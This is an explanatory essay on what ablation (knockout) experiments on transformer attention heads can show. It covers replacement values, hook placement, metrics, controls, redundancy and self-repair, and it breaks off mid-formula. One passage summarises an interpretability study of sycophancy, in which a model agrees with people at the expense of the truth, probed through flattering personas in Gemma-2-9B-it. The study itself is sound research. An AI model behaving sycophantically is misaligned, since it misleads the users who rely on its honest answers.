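# What causal ablation experiments in transformers can and cannot establish about training dynamics

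## What a knockout is and what training dynamics are

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in almost all current large language models. Given a stretch of text, it returns a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. It has many small components, including attention heads, which move information from one place in the text to another. An ablation, or knockout, disables one of these components in a trained model. The experimenter replaces the component's output with zero or some other stand-in, runs the model again and measures how its predictions change. Researchers usually do this to find out which parts of the model an ability depends on.

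A model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes, start at random values, and training changes them over many thousands of small steps. Training dynamics are how weights, components and abilities change during training, and what causes those changes. Researchers who find that an ability depends on some head often also want to say how the head arose, or what in the training text gave rise to it. Whether a knockout can support such a claim depends on exactly what it alters.

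### From tokens to a sum over heads

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length $d$ runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in very large ones. Each position in the text keeps its own vector throughout the network, and every layer adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, but layers influence one another by writing to it and reading from it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score per vocabulary token. These scores are called logits, and a softmax (exponentiate each score, then divide by the total) turns them into probabilities.

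A layer has two parts, an attention block and a small feed-forward network called the MLP. The MLP processes each position separately. Only the attention block moves information between positions, through its heads.

Each head computes three vectors per position from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, by dot product. A softmax converts the comparisons into attention weights that sum to one, and the head's result is the average of the value vectors under those weights. Queries and keys settle where the information comes from; values settle what it is. For head $h$, leaving out the mask that hides later tokens,

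$$A_h=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_hK_h^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right),\qquad O_h=A_hV_h,$$

where each row is a token position and $d_h$, the length of the head's vectors, is often 64 or 128.

A vector of that length does not fit into the residual stream. The block therefore lays the results of its $H$ heads side by side and multiplies the whole row by one matrix, the output projection $W_O$, which maps it to length $d$. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, give this textbook form, and in it the heads look thoroughly mixed. Elhage and colleagues show that the same product splits cleanly. Cut $W_O$ into $H$ blocks of rows, one per head, and

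$$\mathrm{Attn}(x)=[O_1;\dots;O_H]\,W_O=\sum_{h=1}^{H}O_hW_O^{(h)}.$$

For example, if there are two heads that each output two numbers, the top two rows of $W_O$ multiply only head 1's numbers, the bottom two rows multiply only head 2's, and matrix multiplication adds the results. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the same sum for recent models with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values. Each head still has its own queries and its own block of $W_O$, so the sum still has one term per head.

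The sum is exact, but it covers only one attention block. Later layers rescale the residual stream, compute attention softmaxes from it and pass it through nonlinear MLPs, so a head's influence on the final prediction depends on everything else in the stream. The effects of removing two heads separately therefore need not add up to the effect of removing both together.

### The effect of a knockout

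To knock out head $h$, the experimenter replaces $O_h$ with a substitute $\tilde O_h$ and lets the rest of the computation run as usual. Let $M$ be some measure of behaviour for which higher is better. The knockout effect is then the average drop over a set of test inputs $x$:

$$\Delta_M(h)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[M(x)-M(x;\,O_h\leftarrow\tilde O_h)\big].$$

The simplest substitute is zero, but there are others, and the choice affects the result. Kadir and colleagues define $M$ as the log-probability of the first token of the correct answer. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, sums log-probabilities over the whole answer. If a knockout halves the probability of a one-token answer, from 0.8 to 0.4, the effect is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats (the unit of natural logarithms). A negative effect means the model did better without the head. A full survey takes one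 run over the test inputs per head. GPT-2 small, the model in Huang's main experiments, has twelve layers of twelve heads, so surveying it takes 144 runs.

In the formula, the effect of head 5 depends on the measure, the test inputs and the substitute as well as on the head. Changing any of the first three can change the number even when the head stays the same, so the effect is not a property of the head alone.

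Papers also use "a head's output" in two senses. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) describes both, $O_h$ before the projection and $O_hW_O^{(h)}$ after it. Zeroing either one has the same effect, because zero times a matrix is zero. But the experimenter has to intervene where the heads are still separate. In GPT-2, Huang does this at the input to the output projection, where each head occupies its own slice.

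Removing a head's term from the stream changes the input to every later layer. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the operation as a gate on each component. Closing the gate removes the component's contribution to the stream and its effect on all later layers, but does not change the learned parameters. Kadir and colleagues close the gate at every token position, so that the head cannot act through an earlier position either.

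A head can therefore affect the prediction directly or through later layers, and *Successor Heads* (2023) measures these effects separately. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter leaves the rest of the computation intact and swaps only the head's term in the final sum. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter swaps the head's output in place, lets later layers respond, and then restores the original term in the final sum. An ordinary knockout changes both routes at once, so it measures the total effect.

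### Two heads that continue a repeated sequence

Most studies of how heads arise use the same test case, the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". A reader expects "sat" next, because "sat" followed "cat" before. A transformer can also predict "sat", using two heads in different layers.

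The earlier layer contains a previous-token head, which attends from each token to the one before it. At the first "sat", it attends to "cat" and writes information about "cat" into the residual stream at that position. The stream there now encodes both "sat" and the token that preceded it. The induction head is in a later layer. At the second "cat", it forms a query that matches keys encoding "preceded by cat". The key at "sat" matches, so the head attends to "sat", and its values and its block of the output projection use that attention to raise the logit for "sat".

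In a standard transformer, this mechanism needs at least two layers. A head computes an attention score from the vectors at two positions, the one it attends from and the one it attends to. The score can depend on the fact that "cat" precedes "sat" only if an earlier layer has written that fact into the vector at "sat". Elhage and colleagues describe this as shifting the keys by one token, and they call the dependence of one head's keys on another head's output K-composition. The two heads form a small circuit, which is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

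The mechanism doesn't depend on which tokens are involved, so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by a test on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics don't help predict the next token. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current token last time (prefix matching) and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Heads meet these two conditions to varying degrees, so researchers compute scores and choose a cutoff.

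The continuation of "The cat" is a simple example of in-context learning, in which a model improves at a task by using material in the prompt, with no change to its weights. Some researchers measure this by giving a model a few solved examples of a task. Olsson and colleagues use a broader measure, the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, where loss is the negative log-probability of the correct token. The score is more negative when the model gains more from the text in between.

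The previous-token head also shows why the route of an effect matters. It contributes to the induction circuit mainly through the induction head's keys, and a measurement of its direct effect would leave that contribution out entirely. Olsson and colleagues distinguish a full ablation from a pattern-preserving one, which removes a head's contribution to later heads' output vectors but keeps its contribution to their attention patterns. If the previous-token head is ablated in the pattern-preserving way, the induction head still attends to "sat", so the measured effect would miss the previous-token head's main contribution to the circuit.

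### How a model comes by its weights

A head passes the test for induction on the strength of its present behaviour, whatever produced it. What produced it is training. At step $t$ the training program takes a batch of text $B_t$, computes the loss on it, and works out the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction and rate at which the loss would change. An optimiser converts the gradient into an update:

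$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t\,u_t,$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $u_t$ is the processed gradient. In Adam, a common optimiser, $u_t$ draws on running averages of earlier gradients as well, so a batch goes on acting for some time after its own step.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of $\theta_t$ from one moment in training. Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, provides a good set of checkpoints. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained eight sizes of model on each of two versions of a public text collection, with about two million tokens per step and about 300 billion in all. They released 154 checkpoints for every model: one at the random start, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the rest at intervals of 1,000 steps. They also published the order of the data, so outsiders can reconstruct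 exactly which text a model had seen by any checkpoint.

A random seed is the number that determines a program's random choices. In language-model training, it usually fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. For *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained five of the smaller Pythia sizes nine more times each, using the same training data and settings but different seeds. Their software shuffles whole documents before packing them into training sequences, so a new seed changes which passages share a sequence as well as when they appear in training.

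A model's training history consists of the training data, their order, the random seed, the architecture and the optimiser settings. Training dynamics are the changes in the model that this history produces over the course of training. A series of checkpoints records these changes and can show that one component appeared before another, but it does not by itself show whether the earlier component was needed for the later one to form.

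### The causal chain and three questions

The pieces now form a chain. Write $D$ for the data, $s$ for the seed, $a$ for the architecture and $o$ for the optimiser settings. Then, apart from small irregularities of hardware,

$$\theta=\mathrm{Train}(D,s,a,o),\qquad \text{behaviour on } x=f_{a,\theta}(x).$$

The architecture affects a model's behaviour both by shaping training and by defining the computation that uses the trained weights. The data, seed and optimiser affect behaviour only through the weights. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar chain, from patterns in the data through the training process to internal structure, and then to behaviour in new situations.

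A knockout acts only on the last link. It changes the computation $f_{a,\theta}(x)$ but not $\theta$ or the training that produced it. Olsson and colleagues loosely compare it to a gene knockout in biology, and the comparison works well for questions about present function. But a standard knockout mouse lacks the gene from conception and develops without it. Knocking out a component of a fully trained transformer is more like injuring an adult brain, because the model has already developed with that component in place.

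If an engineer wrote an induction circuit into a small transformer by hand, and training produced exactly the same weights in a second one, every knockout would give the same number in both. This is because $\Delta_M(h)$ depends only on the current model, the test inputs and the substitute. Inferring a model's history from that number requires further knowledge of what training tends to produce. The training data alone does not determine the model's structure either. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues stress this underspecification, in which many settings of the weights can fit the training data equally well and still compute their answers in different ways.

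This is why it helps to keep three questions apart. For a head $h$ that scores high on induction, they come out as follows.

A knockout directly addresses what a head does now, including whether the prediction of "sat" depends on it, on which inputs, and by which route. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) frames the question narrowly as one of behavioural necessity, meaning how performance changes when a head's contribution is removed.

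Training dynamics concern how $h$ came to do that. The previous-token head may have had to form first, or $h$ may have had a different function earlier in training. Checkpoints can show the order of events. But a claim that one component's formation caused another's is about what would have happened if the first hadn't formed, so testing it directly requires intervening during training.

*Which data made it do so?* Here the relevant comparison is between two sets of weights. If $S$ is the induction score and $D'$ is the training data without some group of examples, the quantity of interest is

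$$S\big(\mathrm{Train}(D,s,a,o)\big)-S\big(\mathrm{Train}(D',s,a,o)\big).$$

No term in this expression is a knockout of the finished model. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) make the same distinction between showing that a circuit exists and explaining which data caused it to form. Kadir and colleagues, who localise heads by knockout, also treat which training examples formed a unit as a separate, prior question.

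If the seed changes too, the comparison can't rely on the heads' positions. Heads within a standard layer are interchangeable at the start of training, because swapping two of them, together with their blocks of $W_O$, leaves the layer's function unchanged. We therefore have no particular reason to match layer 5, head 3 in one run with layer 5, head 3 in another, and $S$ has to select heads by what they do, wherever they are in the model.

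## Knockouts in a finished model

Researchers studying how an ability formed usually start by finding the heads it depends on in the finished model. A knockout can find them, but the experimenter must choose what to replace a head with, where in the code to intervene, how to score the model, and which other heads to compare. A mistake in any of these choices still produces a neat list of important heads, but the list may be wrong.

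### What to put in the head's place

Researchers mostly use one of three substitutes. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the head's average output over a dataset, and resampling ablation sets it to whatever the head produced on another, randomly chosen input. The difference is easiest to see if we split the output on input $x$ into a fixed part and a part that varies with the text:

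$$O_h(x)=\bar O_h+v_h(x).$$

Zeroing removes both $\bar O_h$ and $v_h(x)$. Mean ablation keeps $\bar O_h$ and removes $v_h(x)$. Resampling keeps $\bar O_h$ and replaces $v_h(x)$ with $v_h(x')$ from another input $x'$.

Suppose a head adds about 5 to one coordinate of the residual stream, never less than 4 and never more than 6. Training fitted the later layers' weights to inputs that include this contribution. Zeroing the head changes its contribution by about 5, while ordinary text changes it by at most 1 in either direction. The model may then do badly because its later layers receive inputs unlike those in training, even if the head carried no useful information about the text. Researchers call such an intervention off-distribution. Huang, whose GPT-2 experiments used only zeroing, lists this as a limitation. According to Kadem and Zheng, the field has no principled way to tell when the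 shift is large enough to invalidate a result.

Mean ablation avoids the jump in this example, but an average can also be an unusual value. If a head outputs 3 on half of all inputs and −3 on the other half, its mean is 0, which it never produces. Resampling uses only values the head does produce, but it takes them from other prompts. When a model is copying a word from earlier in its prompt, a head's output from another prompt may promote that other prompt's word. The score then falls partly because the head's original signal is missing and partly because the replacement promotes the wrong word.

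The three substitutes therefore measure different kinds of dependence on the head. Zeroing measures how much the model depends on the head adding anything. Mean ablation measures how much the model depends on the head's output varying from input to input, and resampling measures how much it depends on that output matching the current input.

Redwood Research's post *Causal Scrubbing* argues for resampling. When researchers say that a component doesn't matter for some behaviour, they usually mean that its output carries no information relevant to that behaviour, not that the output could be replaced with enormous numbers without any effect. Resampling tests this claim because it keeps the usual spread of values and breaks only their connection with the input. On this view, zeroing and averaging test a slightly different model from the one under study. The argument is convincing for claims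 about information, but an engineer who wants to delete a head to save computation does need to know what zeroing does.

### Where to intervene

Ablation software uses small functions called hooks to intercept values inside a running network. While auditing an existing ablation program, Huang found a hook in the wrong place. In GPT-2 small, each head outputs 64 numbers per token, and each attention block returns 768. To remove a head, the program zeroed 64 consecutive numbers out of the 768, which would work only if each head's output occupied a separate set of 64.

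The heads have separate stretches only before the output projection. After it, every one of the 768 numbers is a sum with contributions from all twelve heads. A correct knockout of head $h$ leaves the first of these expressions, and the misplaced hook leaves the second:

$$\sum_{j\neq h}O_jW_O^{(j)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Big(\sum_{j}O_jW_O^{(j)}\Big)P_h,$$

where $P_h$ is an identity matrix with 64 of its diagonal entries set to zero. With the misplaced hook, all twelve heads lose a twelfth of their output coordinates, and head $h$ keeps the other 704 like the rest.

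Huang ran both versions on a copying task. Each prompt lists four common words in random order and then repeats the first three, and the model has to supply the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the effects measured with the two hooks had a correlation of 0.057, and the two sets of five most important heads did not overlap. On DistilGPT2, a six-layer relative of GPT-2, the correlation was 0.001 and there was again no overlap.

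The faulty program's output would not have alerted its user, because it included an effect for every head and a ranking with a clear top five. Huang's code therefore tests the hook before any experiment starts. It checks that the hook zeroes the requested slice of the projection's input and leaves every other entry unchanged, and that the model's output returns exactly to normal after the hook is removed.

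### Accuracy and log-probability

GPT-2 small completed 99.5% of Huang's 200 copying prompts correctly. It got none of 200 sums right when adding two numbers between 1 and 20. Accuracy is a poor measure of knockout effects on both tasks.

On the sums, accuracy can't fall any further, so every knockout looks harmless. On the copying prompts, it falls only when a knockout is strong enough to push another word into first place. The correct word's mean log-probability was −0.83 nats, a probability of about 0.44, so GPT-2 small typically gives it less than even odds but still ranks it first almost every time. A knockout that lowered its log-probability by 0.41 nats would reduce its probability from 0.44 to 0.29, a drop of about a third, but accuracy would not change if every other word stayed below 0.29.

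Log-probability captures that loss, so Huang uses it to select and test heads. It can also rise or fall on the sums, where its mean was −7.44 nats, but those changes are harder to interpret. A model that gives the correct sum a probability below one in a thousand isn't doing arithmetic in any useful sense. If a knockout lowers that probability further, it has probably damaged something more general, such as the tendency to follow an equals sign with a number.

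### Choosing heads and judging their effect

An experimenter who measures 144 heads and reports the five largest effects will tend to overstate them, because heads whose measured effects are inflated by the choice of prompts are more likely to make the list. Huang dealt with this by choosing heads on 100 copying prompts and measuring their effects again on another 100. The ranking hardly changed (the rank correlation over all 144 heads was 0.974), so the choice of prompts was a small problem here. It could be a much larger one with fewer prompts or more varied text.

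On the held-out prompts, the five chosen heads had a mean effect of 0.412 nats, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.353 to 0.474. This is the average of five separate knockouts, not the effect of removing all five heads at once.

Huang compared the 0.412 effect with those of 1,000 random sets of five heads, whose mean effects averaged 0.029 nats. Because the chosen heads may simply come from more sensitive layers, Huang drew another 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen set, excluding the chosen heads. These matched controls averaged 0.051 nats. None of the 2,000 sets reached 0.412, which gives $p\approx0.001$ for each comparison.

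The effect is real, replicates on new prompts and is far larger than the effect of zeroing an arbitrary head, but this doesn't show that the five heads are induction heads. Three are in the first layer, one is in the second and one is in the last. A first-layer head can't be an induction head, which needs input from an earlier layer. The three may do early processing that many later heads rely on, or zeroing them may just disrupt everything downstream. The matched controls don't settle this, since other first-layer heads may have smaller outputs and so cause less disruption when zeroed. Huang doesn't claim that the five compute induction. A researcher who assumed they did and traced them through training would be studying how something other than induction develops.

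### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A large held-out effect is evidence that the head is necessary, meaning that the model as it stands does worse at the task without it. A set of components is sufficient for a behaviour if the model keeps the behaviour when the experimenter knocks out everything else. An effect is specific if it is larger for the behaviour being studied than for others. Kadem and Zheng note that head ablations mainly test necessity.

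Huang tested specificity by subtracting each head's effect on the sums from its effect on copying. For the five chosen heads the difference was 0.139 nats, so zeroing them also had an effect of about 0.27 nats on the sums, two thirds of the effect on copying. Random sets of heads had a mean difference of 0.011 nats but varied widely, and in 7.8% of comparisons the random set's difference was at least as large as that of the chosen heads ($p=0.078$). Before seeing any further data, Huang committed to a single larger run with 500 prompts per task. The effect on copying was again larger than for both sets of controls, but the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 nats ($p=0.274$).

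On DistilGPT2, the same procedure did find specificity, with a difference of 0.492 nats against 0.023 for random heads ($p = 0.001$). So the test can detect specificity, but it found none for GPT-2 small's five heads. The arithmetic task is an awkward comparison, however, because neither model can do it. A control task the models can do would show more directly whether removing these heads spares other abilities, but Huang did not try any other control tasks.

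A single head often takes part in several behaviours, which makes it hard to show that a head is specific to one of them. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic built a tool for browsing what heads attend to across ordinary text. In *HeadVis*, they used it to re-examine an early head in the model Claude Haiku 3.5 that previous work had connected with measuring the width of a line of text. The head attends from one line break to an earlier one, but also between the two tokens that make up a year such as 1776, and between the pieces of long words. If a researcher knocked it out on line-wrapping prompts alone, it might look like a line-width head, and on prompts full of dates it might look like a date head, so the conclusion depends partly on the choice of test prompts. *HeadVis* examined attention and the vectors inside the head, not knockouts, so it doesn't show how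 much the model depends on the head for each of the three behaviours.

Tests of sufficiency usually concern whole circuits, because one head can rarely do much alone. Researchers tested a proposed circuit in GPT-2 small by mean-ablating every component outside it and checking what the circuit could still do. A circuit can pass this test and still contain unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) examined several published circuits with formal statistical tests. For two of them, removing 20% of the connections had little effect on how well the circuit imitated the full model.

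A set of directions can also be nearly sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary for it. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with people at the expense of the truth. They looked for directions in the residual stream that distinguish a flattering persona from a neutral one. Adding eight such directions to a neutral run at layer 18 recovered, on average, 98% of the shift towards flattering behaviour. They also removed 32 such directions from a flattering run at the same layer. The effect beyond that of removing random directions was less than 1% of the effect of zeroing the whole layer, so the model could evidently produce the shift without them.

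Redwood Research's causal scrubbing method tests a whole explanation at once. The researcher diagrams what each component supposedly computes and which other components it depends on. A program then works back from the model's output, swapping in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should not hurt performance. The replacement can come from any input if the component is supposedly irrelevant, but if the component supposedly computes some value, the replacement must come from an input with the same value.

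For example, suppose the explanation is that component A only checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. When the model runs on (5, 6, 7), the program may replace A's output with its output on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 both pass the check. If A also responds to the second number, the swap will introduce errors. After making as many of these swaps as the explanation allows, the program compares the model's loss with its original loss. A marked rise means the explanation leaves out something important. An unchanged loss does not establish that the explanation is correct, because the test only checks whether the explanation groups inputs correctly. Redwood Research acknowledges that some wrong explanations can pass.

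### Heads picked by their attention patterns

A single run of the model yields every head's attention pattern, so these patterns are a quick way to guess which heads matter. Jain and colleagues checked such guesses against knockouts. They gave Gemma-2-9B-it, an open model from Google, descriptions of 948 situations in which someone is under social pressure to agree. The model played a neutral persona and three sycophantic ones, one agreeing out of warmth, one to win approval and one to avoid conflict.

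The researchers computed six measures for each of 96 heads in six layers, including how widely the head spread its attention, how much of that attention fell on the persona description, and how large the head's output was. They also zeroed the heads one at a time and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

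Before the knockouts, Jain and colleagues had a candidate head for each persona. Their candidates were L30H13 (layer 30, head 13) for conflict avoidance and L30H15 for approval-seeking. Zeroing either head produced a divergence below 0.00025 under every persona, compared with 0.018 for the largest effect they list in layer 22. Only zeroing L18H12, the candidate for the warm persona, had the effect they expected. Another head, L26H12, shifted its attention more than any other when the model adopted a sycophantic persona, but removing it barely changed the output. They conclude that its attention shifted because of what earlier layers had computed and had little influence on what the model wrote.

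A near-zero effect can also occur when later components compensate for a missing head (self-repair). "Inert" therefore means that the output hardly changed under this particular knockout. The result still shows that removing a head with a striking attention pattern may have little effect.

The measures could also miss heads. Jain and colleagues single out L30H7, which stood out on none of the six measures and which they found only by ablation. Part of their case rests on a ratio, the effect of zeroing a head divided by the effect of replacing its output with an average. For L30H7 the ratio was between 13 and 23, the highest of any head. They interpret a high ratio as a sign that the head carries information about the persona that an average can't replace. But the definition seems to imply the opposite, because if zeroing does many times more damage than inserting the average, the average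 is a good replacement, and most of the damage from zeroing comes from losing the fixed part $\bar O_h$.

Jain and colleagues have better evidence from a direct comparison between personas. Zeroing L30H7 disturbed the warm persona's predictions 2.34 times as much as it disturbed the other two on average. With a threshold of 1.5 on the same measure, 26 of the 96 heads were selective for the warm persona, and none were selective for either of the others. They take this to mean that the warm persona has dedicated heads, but it could also mean that predictions under that persona are easier to disturb in general. All six layer-22 heads for which they give figures affected the warm persona most, including one they regard as general-purpose. Dividing each head's effect by the effect of random heads under the same persona would help separate the two explanations.

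### What else a claim about a head's role requires

If a knockout shows that a model depends on a head for, say, subtraction, one might infer that the head holds the instruction to subtract. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, ran four tests of such claims on versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons between numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times, with factual questions as a control.

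To test necessity, Quirke knocked out each head by zeroing it at every position, and looked for heads whose removal lowered the log-probability of the right answer more on one type of prompt than on any other. In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt type, this produced a clearly selective set of five heads. To test decodability, Quirke checked whether a simple classifier could identify the prompt type from the heads' outputs. With all five heads together, it was right between 76% and 93% of the time.

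To test whether the damage could be reversed, Quirke zeroed a head's output at every position, then restored the original output at some of them. In Qwen, head L0H0 was important for prompts about clock times. Restoring its output over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it over the answer repaired 6%, so L0H0 contributes mainly while the model is processing the prompt.

That makes L0H0 a good candidate for holding the instruction, and the transfer test checked this directly. Quirke recorded the head's output on a prompt that asked the model to add a number of hours to a time, and inserted it into a matching prompt that asked the model to subtract. If the output held an instruction to add, the model should have switched to adding. The log-probability of the first prompt's answer rose by 1.209 nats. But when the inserted output came from a prompt that asked for the same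 operation as the receiving prompt, the corresponding rise was 1.338 nats. The log-probabilities of other answers, including impossible ones, also rose. The head's output had carried over a good deal of general context from its original prompt, and the results don't show that it carried a specific instruction to add.

Quirke gives results for nine heads or sets of heads, all of which passed the tests of necessity and decodability:

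| Model and prompts | Head | Share of damage repaired over the prompt | Effect of transfer on the other prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, arithmetic | L23H12 | 0.02 | not tested as a prompt-side head |
| Qwen, clock times | L0H0 | 0.82 | no more than controls |
| Llama, digits | L0H5 | 1.00 | +0.001 nats |
| Llama, comparison | L8H11 | 0.95 | −0.21 nats |
| Llama, comparison | L6H4 | 1.04 | −0.02 nats |
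| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 1.02 | +0.001 nats |
| Mistral, dates | top five | 0.98 | −0.006 nats |
| Mistral, comparison | L8H1 | 0.95 | no more than controls |
| Mistral, comparison | top five | 0.83 | no more than controls |

Eight of the nine attention heads passed three tests and failed the fourth. The exception, L23H12, acts almost only while the model is producing its answer, so it was not a candidate for holding an instruction from the prompt.

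Some of the passes are weaker evidence than they appear. For comparisons in Mistral, a classifier that used the outputs of all five chosen heads identified the type of prompt with 91% accuracy. But a classifier that used only L8H1's output to identify which of five comparisons the prompt asked for, such as the largest or the smallest number, was right only 4% of the time. If a head's output doesn't distinguish "largest" from "smallest", a failure to transfer one of them isn't surprising.

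The failed transfer tests also support only limited conclusions. Quirke ran the full test in only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation, and showed that the general technique works under easier conditions. An average internal state taken from worked examples raised Qwen's success on comparisons from 27% to 80% when the new prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison. Most of the head tests were of this harder kind, so Quirke does not conclude that these models lack transferable instructions. The instructions may be spread over many heads or be in components that Quirke did not test. The results do establish that passing the usual three tests is not enough to show what computation a head carries.

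The knockout looked specific to arithmetic when Quirke scored it by log-probability, but not when Quirke counted exact answers. Removing the five arithmetic heads chosen for Qwen lowered log-probability by 0.364 nats on arithmetic and by at most 0.051 on any other type of prompt. On a larger set of prompts, exact-answer accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points on arithmetic and by as much as 10 on the other types.

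### The strongest claim a knockout supports

If the hook is in the right place, the measure is not near its floor or ceiling, and the controls are fair, a knockout supports the claim that, for a given model and input distribution, replacing a head's output with a particular value lowers the measure by a certain average amount, and that this drop is larger than the drop from comparable heads on inputs that were not used to select the head. If the experimenter also tested other tasks, the claim can add that the drop is larger on one task than on the others.

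Huang's main experiment shows that in GPT-2 small, on prompts that list four common words and repeat the first three, zeroing one of the five chosen heads lowers the log-probability of the fourth word by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. The larger run did not support the further claim that the chosen heads matter more for copying than for other tasks. The result covers only zeroing, because Huang did not try the other replacement values.

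## Redundant heads and compensation after a knockout

Zeroing a head may barely change a model's predictions for any of three reasons. The head may be idle on those inputs. Several heads may already do the same job in the intact model, so removing one makes little difference (standing redundancy). Or later components may change their output when the head is missing, which offsets part of the effect (self-repair). A researcher who discards every head with a small effect could therefore discard the heads whose development they wanted to trace.

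### An example with two heads

Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and the probability of the right one depends on the contributions $a$ and $b$ of two heads:

$$p=\sigma(a+b-2),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Each head contributes 4, and a knockout sets its contribution to zero. The intact model gives the right answer a probability of $\sigma(6)=0.998$. Removing either head lowers this to $\sigma(2)=0.881$, and removing both lowers it to $\sigma(-2)=0.119$. If the model picks the more probable answer, its accuracy doesn't change until both heads are removed.

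Removing either head alone lowers the log-probability of the right answer by only 0.124 nats and doesn't affect accuracy, so both heads look unimportant. Removing both lowers it by 2.12 nats, about seventeen times as much, which shows that the task depends on the pair. A keep-only-one knockout, which removes all but one head of a group, shows that either head can do the job alone. Log-probability helps less here than it did with Huang's copying prompts, because it also flattens out when the right answer is nearly certain. The logit doesn't flatten out, and it falls by 4 when either head is removed and by 8 when both are.

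In this example, neither head responds to the other's absence. To turn it into a case of self-repair, suppose that head B contributes only 1 while head A is present, and 4 when A is missing. The two cases then give these probabilities:

| Intervention | Standing redundancy | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 0.953 |
| Remove A | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Remove A and hold B at its intact output | 0.881 | 0.269 |
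| Remove both | 0.119 | 0.119 |

Removing A gives the same probability in both cases, and the two cases also match after removing both heads. Keeping only B gives 0.881 in both, although under self-repair this measures what B can do alone rather than what it did in the intact model. Only freezing B, which means holding its output at its value in the intact model, distinguishes the two cases.

### Removable heads and backup heads

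Michel and colleagues drew attention to redundancy in 2019 with *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* They zeroed each of the 144 heads of BERT, an early transformer from Google, and found that most contributed little to performance on several tasks, according to Kadem and Zheng. This doesn't mean the model could lose most of its heads at once. Kadem and Zheng point out that such tests assume a head's effect doesn't depend on which other heads are present, an assumption that often fails.

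Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) discovered backup heads while studying how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". They traced this prediction to a circuit of 26 heads. Three of them, the name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. To knock out a head, the researchers replaced its output with its average over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. The average preserves the information that a name comes next, but not which name.

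Removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" by only 5%. Eight other heads, which had contributed much less in the intact model, now copied the name. Wang and colleagues called them backup name movers.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this change and ran the freezing test in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing the backups at their intact outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. The rise in their output therefore supported the answer, which is self-repair. But the backups contributed 0.57 before anything was removed, so there was some standing redundancy too.

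Some of the compensation came from two heads in GPT-2 small that normally lower the logits of names the model is about to predict. When the name movers are missing, these heads have less to suppress. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), they account for 39% of the self-repair in this circuit.

### How much later components restore

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for compensation in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter relative of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and knocked out one attention layer at a time by resampling. They compared each layer's direct effect on the model's preferred answer with the total effect of removing that layer.

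In one experiment on a 32-layer model, removing a middle layer led to changes in later layers that restored about 70% of the answer's lost logit. Sometimes a later attention layer increased its support for the answer. Late MLPs, which normally push down the leading answer, also did so less when its support fell. When layer 23 was removed, nearly all the compensation came from the MLPs.

Removing a whole layer is drastic, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads by resampling, on ordinary text in several model families. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to that logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

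Researchers found self-repair after ablating many late heads one at a time, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

Part of the repair required no other head or MLP to change. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the final residual stream by a scale factor $S$, which is proportional to the length of the (centred) vector. This step is called LayerNorm. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and everything that remains grows. The change in the logit is

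$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

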